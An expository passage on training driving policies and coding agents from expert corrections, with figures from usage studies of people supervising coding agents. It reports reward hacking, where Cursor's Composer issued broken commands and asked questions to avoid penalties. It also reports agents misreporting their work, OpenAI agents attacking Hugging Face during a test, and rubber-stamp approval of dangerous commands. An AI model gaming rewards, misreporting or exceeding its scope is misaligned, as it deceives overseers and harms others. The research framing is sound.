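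Retraining can make a driving policy too cautious, and tests on dangerous scenes can miss this. Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) give the clearest example in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, although they trained on generated scenes instead of takeovers. They edited reconstructed street scenes to add a parked vehicle and a pedestrian stepping out from behind it, and used a rule-based program to demonstrate how to brake. Each scene had a matching control scene without the pedestrian.

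With the control scenes in training, one of their models, ReCogDrive, avoided a collision in 77 percent of the test scenes with a pedestrian, up from 39 percent. When they removed the control scenes, the rate rose to 94 percent, but only because the model braked indiscriminately. A dataset of takeovers could have the same effect, since it contains many moments when braking was right and few similar moments when it was not.

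After the pedestrian task, they also taught the models to stop at stop signs. With some of the earlier data mixed into the training, the models largely kept their ability to handle pedestrians but learned the new skill less well. ReCogDrive stopped before the line in 67 percent of tests when it was trained only on stop signs, and in 36 percent when it was trained on the pedestrian task first.

### Tests on real vehicles

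Luo and colleagues tested ReCogDrive on a full-size vehicle without further training on real roads. It passed the hidden-pedestrian test safely in four of five attempts, compared with one of five before post-training. If post-training had no effect, a result at least this favourable would occur about one time in ten.

*World Engine* (2026) generates dangerous variations of scenes from real driving logs and trains on them. OpenDriveLab's project website reports that this cut simulated collisions by up to 45.5 percent on a production driving system, and that the retrained system then drove about 200 kilometres in Shanghai without a disengagement. That distance is too short to establish much, because a car that needed a takeover every 67 kilometres on average would still complete it without one about one time in twenty. Zhou and colleagues cite an average of 47,000 kilometres per disengagement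 for autonomous vehicles in the United States, and a car that good would almost always complete the test, with or without retraining.

Neither test used human corrections as the training target. A road test of takeover training would need to compare the old and new policies on the same routes, with drivers who do not know which policy is in control. It would also need to run long enough to record a meaningful number of takeovers.

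## Software-agent experiments with a stronger model as the expert

Researchers who study driving have to reconstruct a street scene to estimate what a car would have done without a takeover. Software tasks are much easier to repeat. Researchers can copy a software project, let one model work on it for twenty turns, hand the copy to another model and run the same tests on both results. A stronger language model, called the teacher, can also replace the human expert in training another model, the student, and can answer thousands of queries without tiring.

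### Why the whole history is the state

A coding agent is a language model connected to a scaffold, a program that carries out the model's commands. In each turn, the model writes some reasoning and a command, such as a search through the project's files, an edit or a test run. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the text so far, and gives the whole text back to the model for its next turn. The run ends when the model submits a patch (its changes to the code) or reaches a limit. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) report that bug-fixing runs can take up to 80 turns.

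The state at turn $t$ is

$$s_t = (x, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}),$$

where $x$ is the task description, $a_i$ is what the model wrote in turn $i$, and $o_i$ is the output that came back. The model's own earlier text is therefore part of its input.

Suppose a calendar program shows the wrong day after 29 February. A teacher might find and open the function that adds days. A student might open the display code, write that the fault is probably in the formatting, and edit the wrong file. The student's files now differ from the teacher's, and its text contains a mistaken diagnosis. Undoing the edit restores the files, but the diagnosis stays in the text and influences every later turn. A car can return to a familiar state by steering back to the middle of its lane, but an agent's history never returns to one that the teacher would have produced.

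### Measuring the distance between student and teacher

Lauffer and colleagues measured this drift for two students, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, that had already learned by behavior cloning from runs of the teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They generated 50 runs for each model on ten bug-fixing problems. A separate model then converted the history at every turn into a list of 4,096 numbers, so that similar histories have similar lists.

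For each turn, they fitted normal distributions to groups of ten runs and computed the Fréchet distance between the student's groups and the teacher's. For a single number with averages $m_1$ and $m_2$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, this distance is

$$(m_1-m_2)^2 + (\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2 .$$

If the student's values have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the teacher's have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the distance is $0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10$.

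The distance fell slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then rose more slowly. The distance between different groups of the teacher's own runs stayed very low, so ordinary variation between runs does not explain the growth.

This is good evidence that a cloned student's histories diverge from its teacher's, but weaker evidence that the divergence causes failures. Each history contains all the earlier turns, so a difference at turn 12 still adds to the distance at turn 40. The distance also includes harmless differences, such as reading the same files in another order. A more direct test would compare the distances in failed runs with those in successful ones.

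### On-policy expert corrections

Lauffer and colleagues generate training data by switching models partway through a task. The student starts each problem, and after a randomly chosen number of turns between 0 and 30, the teacher takes over and works until it submits a patch. The teacher sees the student's history in the teacher's command format, with no hint that another model wrote the earlier turns.

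They call the results on-policy expert corrections. In one example, the student spent 29 turns looking for a bug without finding it. The teacher then found it, wrote a patch and tested it. A dataset of complete teacher runs would probably not show what to do after 29 fruitless turns.

Three rules decide which runs enter the training data:

- The final patch must pass all the problem's unit tests, which are small programs that check whether parts of the code work.
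- The student must not have submitted a patch before the switch.
- The run must not be repetitive, which means no identical command three times in a row and no more than 19 file-reading commands in a row.

Training then uses only the teacher's turns as targets. The student's turns stay in the input but do not count towards the loss.

As in AggreVaTe, the student starts and the teacher finishes, but here the student copies the teacher's actions instead of learning their costs. Letting the teacher finish makes the unit-test filter possible, because only a complete run produces a patch to test. However, most of the teacher's turns then follow its own earlier turns, not the student's, so DAgger's guarantee does not apply, as Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge.

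They evaluated the method on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from the code-hosting site GitHub, each with a checked description and tests. The 32B student had already trained on 2,000 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was also the teacher. Its results after further training were:

| Further training data | Problems resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 2,000 complete teacher runs | 34.4% |
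| 3,000 complete teacher runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 complete teacher runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 complete teacher runs | 40.0% |

The 32B student went from resolving 34.4 percent of the problems to 39.0 percent, which is 23 more problems and a reported relative gain of 13 percent. The 7B student, with a 32B open model as the teacher, had a relative gain of 14 percent. The best 7B model resolved 20.8 percent of the problems, so its absolute gain was probably under three percentage points.

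If the two 32B models' results were independent, a gap of 23 problems in either direction would arise by chance about one time in eight. Both models attempted the same problems, so the true uncertainty may be smaller. Differences in test set-up also affect scores. Another group had published a score of 40.2 percent for a 32B model trained on about 5,000 teacher runs, but Lauffer and colleagues measured 36.4 percent for the same model. This difference is almost as large as the gain from corrections.

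They also grouped the corrections by switch point and trained the student on 372 from each group, plus an equal number of complete teacher runs. The student scored 31.0 percent with switches in turns 0 to 6, 32.4 percent with turns 7 to 15, and 32.6 percent with turns 16 to 30. They conclude that later switches help more. But the highest and lowest scores differ by only eight problems, and the untrained student scored 31.2 percent, so the comparison is weak evidence about timing.

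### When a successful run is a bad example

Lauffer and colleagues also trained students on their own successful runs, without a teacher. This made little difference to the 7B model but severely lowered the 32B model's score, even though every run used for training had passed the unit tests and the repetition filter.

A related test gave a similar result. When the student's turns in the corrections counted as training targets, the 32B model scored 31.8 percent, barely above its score without further training. With those turns masked, it scored 40.0 percent. The 7B model scored 17 percent either way on a smaller version of the benchmark.

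Passing the tests shows only that a run succeeded as a whole, but training copies every turn in it. A student may open the same file in small pieces 25 times and still fix an easy bug, and training on that run reinforces all 25 openings. The repetition filter removed only 8.5 percent of the runs at 7B and 3.6 percent at 32B. Without it, the 7B model scored 11 percent instead of 17, below its starting score of 13.3, and the 32B model scored 36.4 instead of 40.0. Smith and colleagues likewise found that training on a physical robot's autonomous steps made its policy worse.

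### Mixing student and teacher turn by turn

In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) stay closer to the original algorithm. In round $i$, the teacher takes each turn with probability $\beta_i$ and labels every state, regardless of who acts. In each round, they collect 512 new runs and train on those that end with a valid patch, whether or not the patch works.

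The weight $\beta_i$ is 1.0 in the first round, 0.8 in the second and 0.6 in the remaining three. DAgger's guarantee requires the expert's average share of control to shrink towards zero, but here the teacher always takes at least 60 percent of the turns on average. Even at a weight of 0.6, the chance that the student takes all of the next five turns is about 1 percent, so the data contain almost no long stretches of the student working alone, as it will after training.

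They trained two students, with about 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and used a 30B coding model as the teacher. In a variant, the student works alone for up to 40 turns and the teacher then finishes the run. The comparison methods were imitation of complete teacher runs, reinforcement learning from test results, and on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores the student's own runs. The shares of SWE-bench Verified problems resolved were:

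| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Imitation of complete teacher runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Student and teacher mixed by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Li and colleagues could not build 34 of the 500 problems, so these figures cover the other 466. Mixing by turn resolved 18 more problems than on-policy distillation at 4B and 17 more at 8B. Again assuming independence, gaps this large would arise by chance about one time in six at 4B and one time in five at 8B. Chance is less likely because both students improved, but the advantage is still tentative. On 100 held-out problems from the training collection, the 4B student resolved 17 after mixing, 16 after distillation and 15 after imitation, differences too small to rank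 the methods.

The methods also trained on different amounts of data. The teacher attempted 2,338 training tasks, and the imitation baseline kept only the 684 runs whose patches passed the tests. Mixing by turn could use up to 2,560 runs, including failed ones, so some of its advantage over imitation may come from more varied data rather than from states that the student reached. Reinforcement learning used only a 293-task subset.

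Li and colleagues then checked whether the 4B student stayed close to the teacher in its own states. They let it attempt 100 tasks alone and computed the average reverse KL divergence,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_e(a\mid s)}\right],$$

where $a$ is a token that the student $\pi_\theta$ chose in context $s$, and $\pi_e$ is the teacher. A value of 0.10 means that the teacher gives the student's tokens about 90 percent of the probability that the student gave them, on a geometric average.

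With imitation, this divergence fell from 0.27 to 0.10 early in training and later rose to 0.126. With mixed runs, it stayed near 0.10. Covariate shift would produce this pattern, and the divergence was measured on the right states, those the student reaches alone. But overfitting to the 684 runs could cause the same rise.

A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, also assigned a main cause to every failed attempt. The untrained 4B student submitted a patch for only 52 percent of the problems, compared with about 98 percent after imitation, distillation or mixing. Much of the improvement over the untrained model may therefore come from learning to submit a patch. Among submitted patches that failed, syntax or runtime errors accounted for 20.3 percent after imitation (about 70 patches) and 15.9 percent after mixing (about 50). Li and colleagues also compare the reasons for not submitting and conclude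 that the remaining bottleneck is the length of text the model can handle. Only about ten runs per trained model ended without a patch, which is far too few to support that conclusion.

### What a score on SWE-bench Verified means

In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value as a measure of coding ability, after auditing 138 problems that its models often failed to solve. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), at least 59.4 percent of these problems (about 82, or 16 percent of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. In September 2026, Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed".

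These defects distort the scores of the strongest models most, because the audit covered problems that strong models fail. A student that resolves 27 percent of the benchmark would probably solve few of those problems even with correct tests, so the faulty tests are unlikely to explain the differences between training methods.

Contamination is harder to dismiss. Any problems the student had already seen should help every method in a comparison, since all the methods start from the same student. But an untrained student that rarely submits a patch may know some fixes that show only after training teaches it to submit, so the gain over the untrained student could overstate the improvement in bug-fixing. In *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided Qwen3-8B, the 8B model that Li and colleagues used, for mathematics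 and fact-finding questions published before 2024, because its training data run to October 2024 and might contain the answers.

### On-policy distillation

Agarwal and colleagues developed on-policy distillation in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023). Kevin Lu and Thinking Machines Lab, in their post *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025), described the version that Li and colleagues used as a baseline. The student generates a whole run by itself, and the teacher then computes how probable each of the student's tokens would have been under its own policy. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Branching On-Policy Distillation*, give the resulting training signal, which is equal to

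$$\log\frac{\pi_e(a\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)},$$

where $\pi_e$ is again the teacher and $a$ is the student's token. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the signal is $-2.3$, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.8, the signal is $+0.47$ and the token becomes more likely. Averaged over the student's tokens, this procedure reduces the reverse KL divergence that Li and colleagues measured.

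Every token in a run becomes a training signal, and all the states are ones the student reached itself, but the teacher never acts. In the calendar example, the teacher may give the word "formatting" a low probability when the student writes its diagnosis. The student's text still blames the formatting, so the teacher's later scores rate different ways of continuing a mistaken analysis. *Learning from Teacher Continuations at Student States* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the run never shows what an agent with the right diagnosis would do next. The method also needs the teacher's token probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide.

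Another problem is that if a weak student's own runs fail within a few turns, the teacher mostly scores hopeless attempts. In an early comparison by Li and colleagues, distillation reached 13 percent on 100 benchmark problems and mixing by turn reached 20 percent, both after about 3,000 training samples.

Researchers have responded by changing the runs, the teacher or both. Chen and colleagues keep the student's first run and pick up to three points where the student was uncertain and the teacher disagreed with it. The student generates two new continuations from each point, which makes up to seven runs in all, and the teacher scores them. Because the runs share their beginnings, the student generated 19 and 31 percent fewer tokens on two agent benchmarks than it would have with seven separate runs.

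A teacher model can also reinforce a fault, because when given repetitive text it may predict more repetition. Chen and colleagues therefore add a rule-based penalty for unwanted repetition and for failing to stop after the answer. This penalty alone raised the score of plain on-policy distillation from 25.8 to 38.9 percent on three mathematics tests. Adding branching raised it to 44.4 percent, so the penalty accounted for about 70 percent of the total gain.

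The teacher may also be worse at continuing another model's work than at starting its own. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) reports that a teacher averaged 57.8 percent on eight reasoning benchmarks when it solved problems from the start and 53.7 percent when it continued from a student's partial answer. DAgger's theory assumes an expert that knows the right action in any state the learner reaches, and this gap suggests that language-model teachers only partly meet that assumption. Both that paper and *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) propose using reinforcement learning to train the teacher to continue from students' partial answers. In *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?*, this training made the teacher better at continuing but worse at solving problems alone. The evidence comes from reasoning problems, not from agents that run commands.

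Wang and colleagues drop the scoring altogether. In their method, OLIVE, the current student takes five or ten turns, the teacher takes over for up to five, and the student trains on the teacher's turns. New student turns come from the updated model throughout training, and the teacher only has to supply text. They tested a student of 1.7 billion parameters with a 32B teacher in five text-based environments, with these success rates:

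| Environment | Student before | On-policy distillation | OLIVE | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores (ALFWorld) | 19.4% | 22.3% | 40.0% | 52.1% |
| Science experiments (ScienceWorld) | 0.1% | 0.0% | 7.5% | 15.6% |
| Crafting (TextCraft) | 23.0% | 29.5% | 55.3% | 85.5% |
| Following instructions in a grid (BabyAI) | 38.3% | 43.1% | 67.5% | 83.3% |
| Answering questions by search (SearchQA) | 30.5% | 29.6% | 39.1% | 55.1% |

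These gains are much larger than those on software problems. In ScienceWorld, the student almost never succeeded on its own, so scoring its runs taught it nothing useful, but demonstrations from states it had reached did help. In BabyAI, a more elaborate variant of on-policy distillation matched OLIVE. Wang and colleagues describe the paper as ongoing work.

### Can a teacher judge a step when the student takes it?

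Lyu and colleagues argue that DAgger does not suit language-model agents because it requires the teacher to correct every step as it happens, while many actions can be judged only later, when a tool returns its output or the task succeeds or fails. They add that DAgger treats the teacher's corrections as always right, although teacher models make mistakes.

In SCoRe, the teacher waits until the student has finished. If the final answer is wrong, the teacher reads the whole run, finds the earliest mistaken step and rewrites only that step. The student then continues from there. If it fails again, the teacher corrects a later step, up to a total of five corrections. The run enters the training data only if the student eventually succeeds, which is indirect evidence that the corrections were good. Most tasks that needed help needed only one correction.

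The objection applies more to deciding when to take over than to labelling. In DAgger, the teacher's label is the action it would take now, so it doesn't have to judge whether the student's last step was right. If it is unsure about an earlier edit, it can choose to run the tests. But the label may still be a poor guess that hindsight would have improved, and DAgger cannot detect this.

Hindsight also has a drawback, because the teacher in SCoRe sees the correct answer when it looks for the mistake. In one published example, the question was which award the performer of the song "Smoke on the Water" earned. The student identified Deep Purple as the performer and answered with a songwriting award that members of the band had won. The expected answer was the Rock and Roll Hall of Fame, and the teacher's correction was to search for exactly that. Nothing in the student's history pointed to this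 award over the others, so the student can't learn a general rule for finding it. As with any expert that sees more than the learner, copying such corrections may teach the student to guess.

After training on the corrected runs, a 7B student averaged 46.1 on eight mathematics and fact-finding tests, compared with 43.0 for behavior cloning with the same number of tasks. A reinforcement-learning stage then raised the average to 52.3, slightly above the 72B teacher's 51.1. In that stage, the student starts just before its original mistake and earns a reward for a correct final answer, or a smaller one for matching the teacher's correction. When it started from the beginning of each task instead, it averaged 48.4. Two thirds of the gain over cloning came in the reinforcement-learning stage, which still used the teacher's corrections to choose starting points and rewards.

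On four tests of long web searches, SCoRe's 8B student averaged 30.5, compared with 24.2 for on-policy distillation. Lyu and colleagues also prove a bound that grows in proportion to the number of steps. The bound counts all mistaken steps equally, so it does not show that one irreversible mistake would do little harm.

SCoRe trains on the student's own steps as well as the teacher's corrections. Doing so cancelled the gain for Lauffer and colleagues' 32B student but did not affect their 7B student. SCoRe's main student is also a 7B model, and nobody has yet shown whether this choice would harm a larger one.

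### Where to spend the teacher's turns

Teacher turns cost money, and a filter that throws away unsuccessful runs wastes what they cost. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) counts the whole expense, including discarded runs, and compares ways to spend it after initial behavior cloning:

- more complete teacher runs
- continuations from a random point in a student's run to the end of the task, kept only if they succeed
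- short continuations of a few turns, all of them kept
- continuations only of student runs that failed, kept only if the teacher succeeds

Very short continuations are expensive per turn because the teacher has to read the student's whole history before its first turn, while on later turns it can reuse most of that work at about a tenth of the price. Suppose that reading 1,000 new tokens costs 1 unit and writing them costs 5. The student's history has 20,000 tokens, each teacher turn has 500, and the history grows by 1,000 per turn. One teacher turn then costs 22.5 units, while five turns in a row cost about 45, or 9 per turn. The drawback of long continuations is that later states depend more on the teacher's own choices, so the student is less likely to reach them.

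The results favour having the teacher continue for only a few turns. On HotpotQA, which requires searching for several facts, the gains levelled off after two or three turns. On ALFWorld, five turns beat one and used 22 percent fewer teacher tokens than continuing to the end, with little loss of accuracy. Short continuations also beat the best result from complete teacher runs, at 83 percent lower cost on a set of command-line tasks and 20 percent lower cost on HotpotQA.

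Whether filtering is worthwhile depends on what it filters. In the conference abstract of *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, short unfiltered continuations match or exceed the filtered alternatives on HotpotQA. In the full paper, however, continuing only the student's failed runs and then training on three to five turns of each success matched the accuracy of unfiltered data on HotpotQA and ALFWorld at 27 to 42 percent lower cost. Checking whether the student failed saves money because it requires no teacher turns, while checking whether the teacher succeeded discards turns that have already been paid for.

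This is compatible with Lauffer and colleagues' need for filters. Their continuations ran to the end of the task, which leaves room for loops, and the 7B student's teacher was prone to them. A three-turn continuation has much less room to go wrong. The paper's software-related test of short continuations used a small set of command-line tasks, so their advantage on large bug-fixing projects remains uncertain.

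*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* also compares short continuations with on-policy distillation on ALFWorld. Distillation stayed behind throughout a 9.9-hour run on a high-end GPU, while short continuations took 0.67 hours. On HotpotQA, reinforcement learning cost four to six times as much to reach the same accuracy.

### A teacher that can already do the task

All the students in these experiments were small, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and a more capable model was available to correct them. Developers of the strongest models have no such teacher. Lauffer and colleagues suggest, but did not test, alternatives including people, hints that the student does not see, and the same model with much more computing time per answer.

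A teacher helps most on tasks it can solve. Lauffer and colleagues chose training problems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already solved, and 62 percent of the runs it took over from the 32B student passed the tests. On 2,476 additional, harder problems, only 12 percent passed, and the rest produced no training data. Li and colleagues' teacher solved 29 percent of its training tasks in one attempt.

Beyond a certain level, a stronger teacher may not help. *SWE-growth* (2026) reports that a teacher that scored 51.2 percent on a software test trained a student to 31.1 percent after two rounds, while the weaker default teacher trained it to 31.7 percent. The difference is too small to rank the teachers, but a high score alone evidently does not make a good teacher. The paper suggests, but does not test, that demonstration content, output format or compatibility with the student may explain the result.

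The tasks also differ from much real work in that unit tests or known answers identify success, and a failed run changes only a copy that researchers can reset. Several of the methods, including mixing by turn and short unfiltered continuations, could be used to train agents without a test of success, but Lauffer and colleagues' corrections and SCoRe both require one.

These teachers took over at random or preset turns, labelled every turn, or read the run after it ended, so they also never had to notice that something was wrong while the agent was working. The experiments therefore measure what agents can learn from corrections, but not whether a supervisor would step in at the right moment.

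## Evidence from people supervising deployed software agents

Unlike the teacher models, a person using a coding agent at work has to notice a problem before correcting it. Since early 2026, companies and university researchers have published figures on how often users interrupt, redirect or approve these agents. These figures give some idea of whether supervised practice, which taught robot arms to insert memory cards and mount drives in an hour or two, could also work for software tasks that last for hours.

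### How often users step in

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code projects whose developers had installed a logging tool. An exchange is one user message plus everything the agent does before it stops. The usage studies call this a turn, but researchers who train agents use that word for a single command and its output. The sessions contain 229,000 user messages and 2 million commands, or about nine commands per exchange.

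Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, interrupted 4.5 percent of exchanges, or roughly one interruption for every 190 commands. In another 45.7 percent, they let the agent finish and then corrected it, rejected the result or reported a failure. The agent stopped to ask a question in about 3 percent of exchanges.

An interruption resembles a human-gated takeover but produces different data. A person who takes control of a robot arm shows it the right movement, whereas a developer who interrupts an agent may only type an instruction and let it carry on. Developers also rejected a lot of work without showing what they wanted instead. Only 59 percent of the code that agents wrote reached the developers' saved versions, mostly because developers left the rest out.

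The interruption rate also depends on who is supervising. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with about 10 sessions interrupted 5 percent of exchanges, while more experienced users interrupted about 9 percent. Yet experienced users also gave the agent more freedom. Newer users let it run every command without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Anthropic argues that beginners rarely need to interrupt because they approve each command beforehand. As with disengagements in self-driving cars, a higher rate may reflect a different style of supervision instead of a worse agent.

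Anthropic also had its Claude model sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32 percent, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14 percent the user already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. RLIF, the robot method that penalises the learner for every takeover, would treat all of these as mistakes.

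In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 sessions, some from an earlier release of SWE-chat, and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or complained. The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38 percent of episodes, misread the developer's intention in 27 percent, misreported its own work in 23 percent and written faulty code in 18 percent. An episode could belong to several categories. Only 9 percent ended with a visible resolution, so a training procedure that used these logs would often have no record of whether a correction had worked.

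None of these three studies reports retraining a model on the corrections. Researchers have used the SWE-chat sessions to build benchmarks and simulated users, and to test safety tools.

### Approval without scrutiny

Approvals may be unreliable labels for imitation learning, because people may approve commands that are dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users grant 97 percent of the agent's requests for permission to run a command. Most of those commands are probably harmless. To test how people respond to a dangerous one, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

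Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, since the article announces a product that replaces manual approval. The testers also had less to lose in a test environment than in their own projects. Low stakes alone would not explain why they caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, but the testers who saw more requests may have been those who clicked fastest. Expert Intervention Learning assumes that a person who does not step in considers the learner's behavior good enough. This experiment suggests that the assumption fails badly for permission requests.

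Code review shows a similar pattern over a longer period. Developers usually submit their changes as pull requests, which a colleague reads before they enter the project. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out to double its pull requests per engineer with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with at least one written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent.

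The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. They therefore supplied about as many corrections as before, even though agents produced more work. Across the company, the number of pull requests with human comments rose by about two thirds, mostly because more people were reviewing.

The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed flat. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that this measure misses undiscovered defects and code that is hard to maintain. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

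### Help on tasks that take hours

The median logged exchange in Anthropic's data lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers longer tasks that the company's research staff delegated to agents. A model classified each task by outcome and by how long it would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still involved at least one human intervention.

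That figure is good evidence that long tasks often succeed with human help, but it doesn't show how much the help mattered. In the article, OpenAI does not report what people did, how long it took them, whether the tasks would have failed without help, or whether it trained any model on the interventions.

Anthropic reports that, among its own staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Better models would explain both changes, but staff may also have intervened less because they trusted the agent more, and Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

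### Models trained on users' reactions

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, uses reinforcement learning to train its Tab model on whether developers accept or ignore its suggestions. Tab suggests the developer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. This is close to the easiest possible case of learning from users, because each suggestion is small enough for developers to judge at a glance and they respond immediately.

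Cursor extended the approach to Composer, its coding agent. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which they deploy a version of the model, turn users' responses into rewards, update the model, check it against a set of tests and release the result. In a comparison between user groups, agent edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 percent and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent. The article gives neither the number of users nor the margin of error. The gains are modest, but they are direct evidence that training on users' reactions can improve a deployed agent.

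The same article shows that the incentive to avoid correction also exists outside the laboratory. At first, the system discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command. Composer then learned to issue broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those examples were never penalised. Later, it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, since the reward did not penalise code that Composer had not written. It scored better by doing less, like a car that parks to avoid takeovers. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward.

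Most users respond within an hour of Composer's edits. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer as agents work alone for longer, but also more informative, because the user will judge a finished result.

### What labels and corrections cost

DAgger would need a label for every turn, where a turn is one command and its output. If a task has 500 turns and an expert needs two minutes per turn to read the new output and choose the right action, labelling one run takes 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. In the experiment that mixed student and teacher turn by turn, Li and colleagues collected up to 2,560 runs. Labelling that many 500-turn runs by hand would take about 43,000 hours, or more than 20 years of full-time work.

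A correction at the end might take five minutes. The table compares the two for an agent that goes wrong on 2 percent of its turns, and adds a middle option in which a person does a six-minute review after every 50 turns.

| Supervision of one 500-turn run | Expert time | Corrections | Delay after a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label every turn | 17 hours | 10 | None |
| Review every 50 turns | 1 hour | Up to 10 | Up to 50 turns |
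| Correct once at the end | 5 minutes | 1 | Up to 500 turns |

Labelling every turn takes 100 minutes for each mistake found, because 490 of the 500 labels agree with what the agent did. Writing a late correction takes five minutes per mistake, but that excludes the time to find the error and the work that the agent has to redo.

Labelling only a few turns, as Stagger does, saves the expert less work than it seems to, because someone who labels only turn 400 must still read much of the history before it.

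### Where software differs from robotics

Anyone watching a robot can see it miss a grasp within seconds, but a coding agent's misunderstanding of how a program stores dates may surface hours later as a wrong total in a report. A late correction is a poor training signal for the original mistake. With RLIF's discount of 1 percent per step, a penalty at turn 500 shrinks to about a hundredth of its size for a mistake at turn 50, and all the turns in between are penalized more heavily than the mistake.

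An expert can return to a copy of the project saved at turn 50 and continue from there, but someone first has to find out that the error happened at turn 50.

People cannot take over from an agent if they discover what it did only after it has finished. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, too late for anyone to correct them while they were acting. OpenAI shut down the service in which the agents trained and restored it with tighter restrictions, which may prevent a repeat.

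A single mistake does more harm when the action can't be undone, which the theory of DAgger describes as poor recoverability. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 percent of the actions agents take through its programming interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an average run of 500 actions would include four, although such actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work. Tang and colleagues classify 90.5 percent of their episodes as taking up the developer's effort and reducing their trust, without lasting damage. The language model they used to rate severity agreed with human experts 64 percent of the time, so the split is approximate.

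Length is a harder obstacle. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that a single training run can span hundreds of thousands of tokens. At three words for every four tokens and 250 words a minute, reading 200,000 tokens takes 10 hours. People can skim, but skimming leads reviewers to approve without comment. Human involvement also falls as the work gets harder. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87 percent of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

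A stronger model can act as the expert for a small student, but the most capable agents may have no better expert to ask. People's remaining advantage is that they know what they want. When users interrupt, much of what they supply is context the agent could not have had, and OpenAI writes that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. So people may remain good judges of the outcome after they can no longer demonstrate the work. The RLIF results showed that a good judge can be enough, but also that training collapses when the judge is poor, as the testers who approved a dangerous command were.

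### When an agent pursues the wrong goal well

Suppose a developer asks an agent to reduce the number of error alerts a website sends at night. The agent could fix the faults that cause the alerts or raise the threshold for sending one. If it raises the threshold, every command works, the alerts stop, and the agent truthfully reports fewer alerts. The developer sees what they asked for and has no reason to step in.

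People usually take over when they see a sign of incompetence, such as a failed test, a repeated command or a result that looks wrong. A competent agent with the wrong goal gives no such sign, so people are unlikely to take over. The methods that learn from takeovers then treat its run as a success, and Intervention Weighted Regression trains the policy to repeat it.

Robots that make confident errors without asking for help pose a similar problem, but a person watching can still see the cup fall. On the website, nothing visibly goes wrong until a serious fault occurs and no alert is sent. An expert who labelled every turn, as in the 17-hour method, could object as soon as the agent opened the alert settings, if they knew the purpose of the request.

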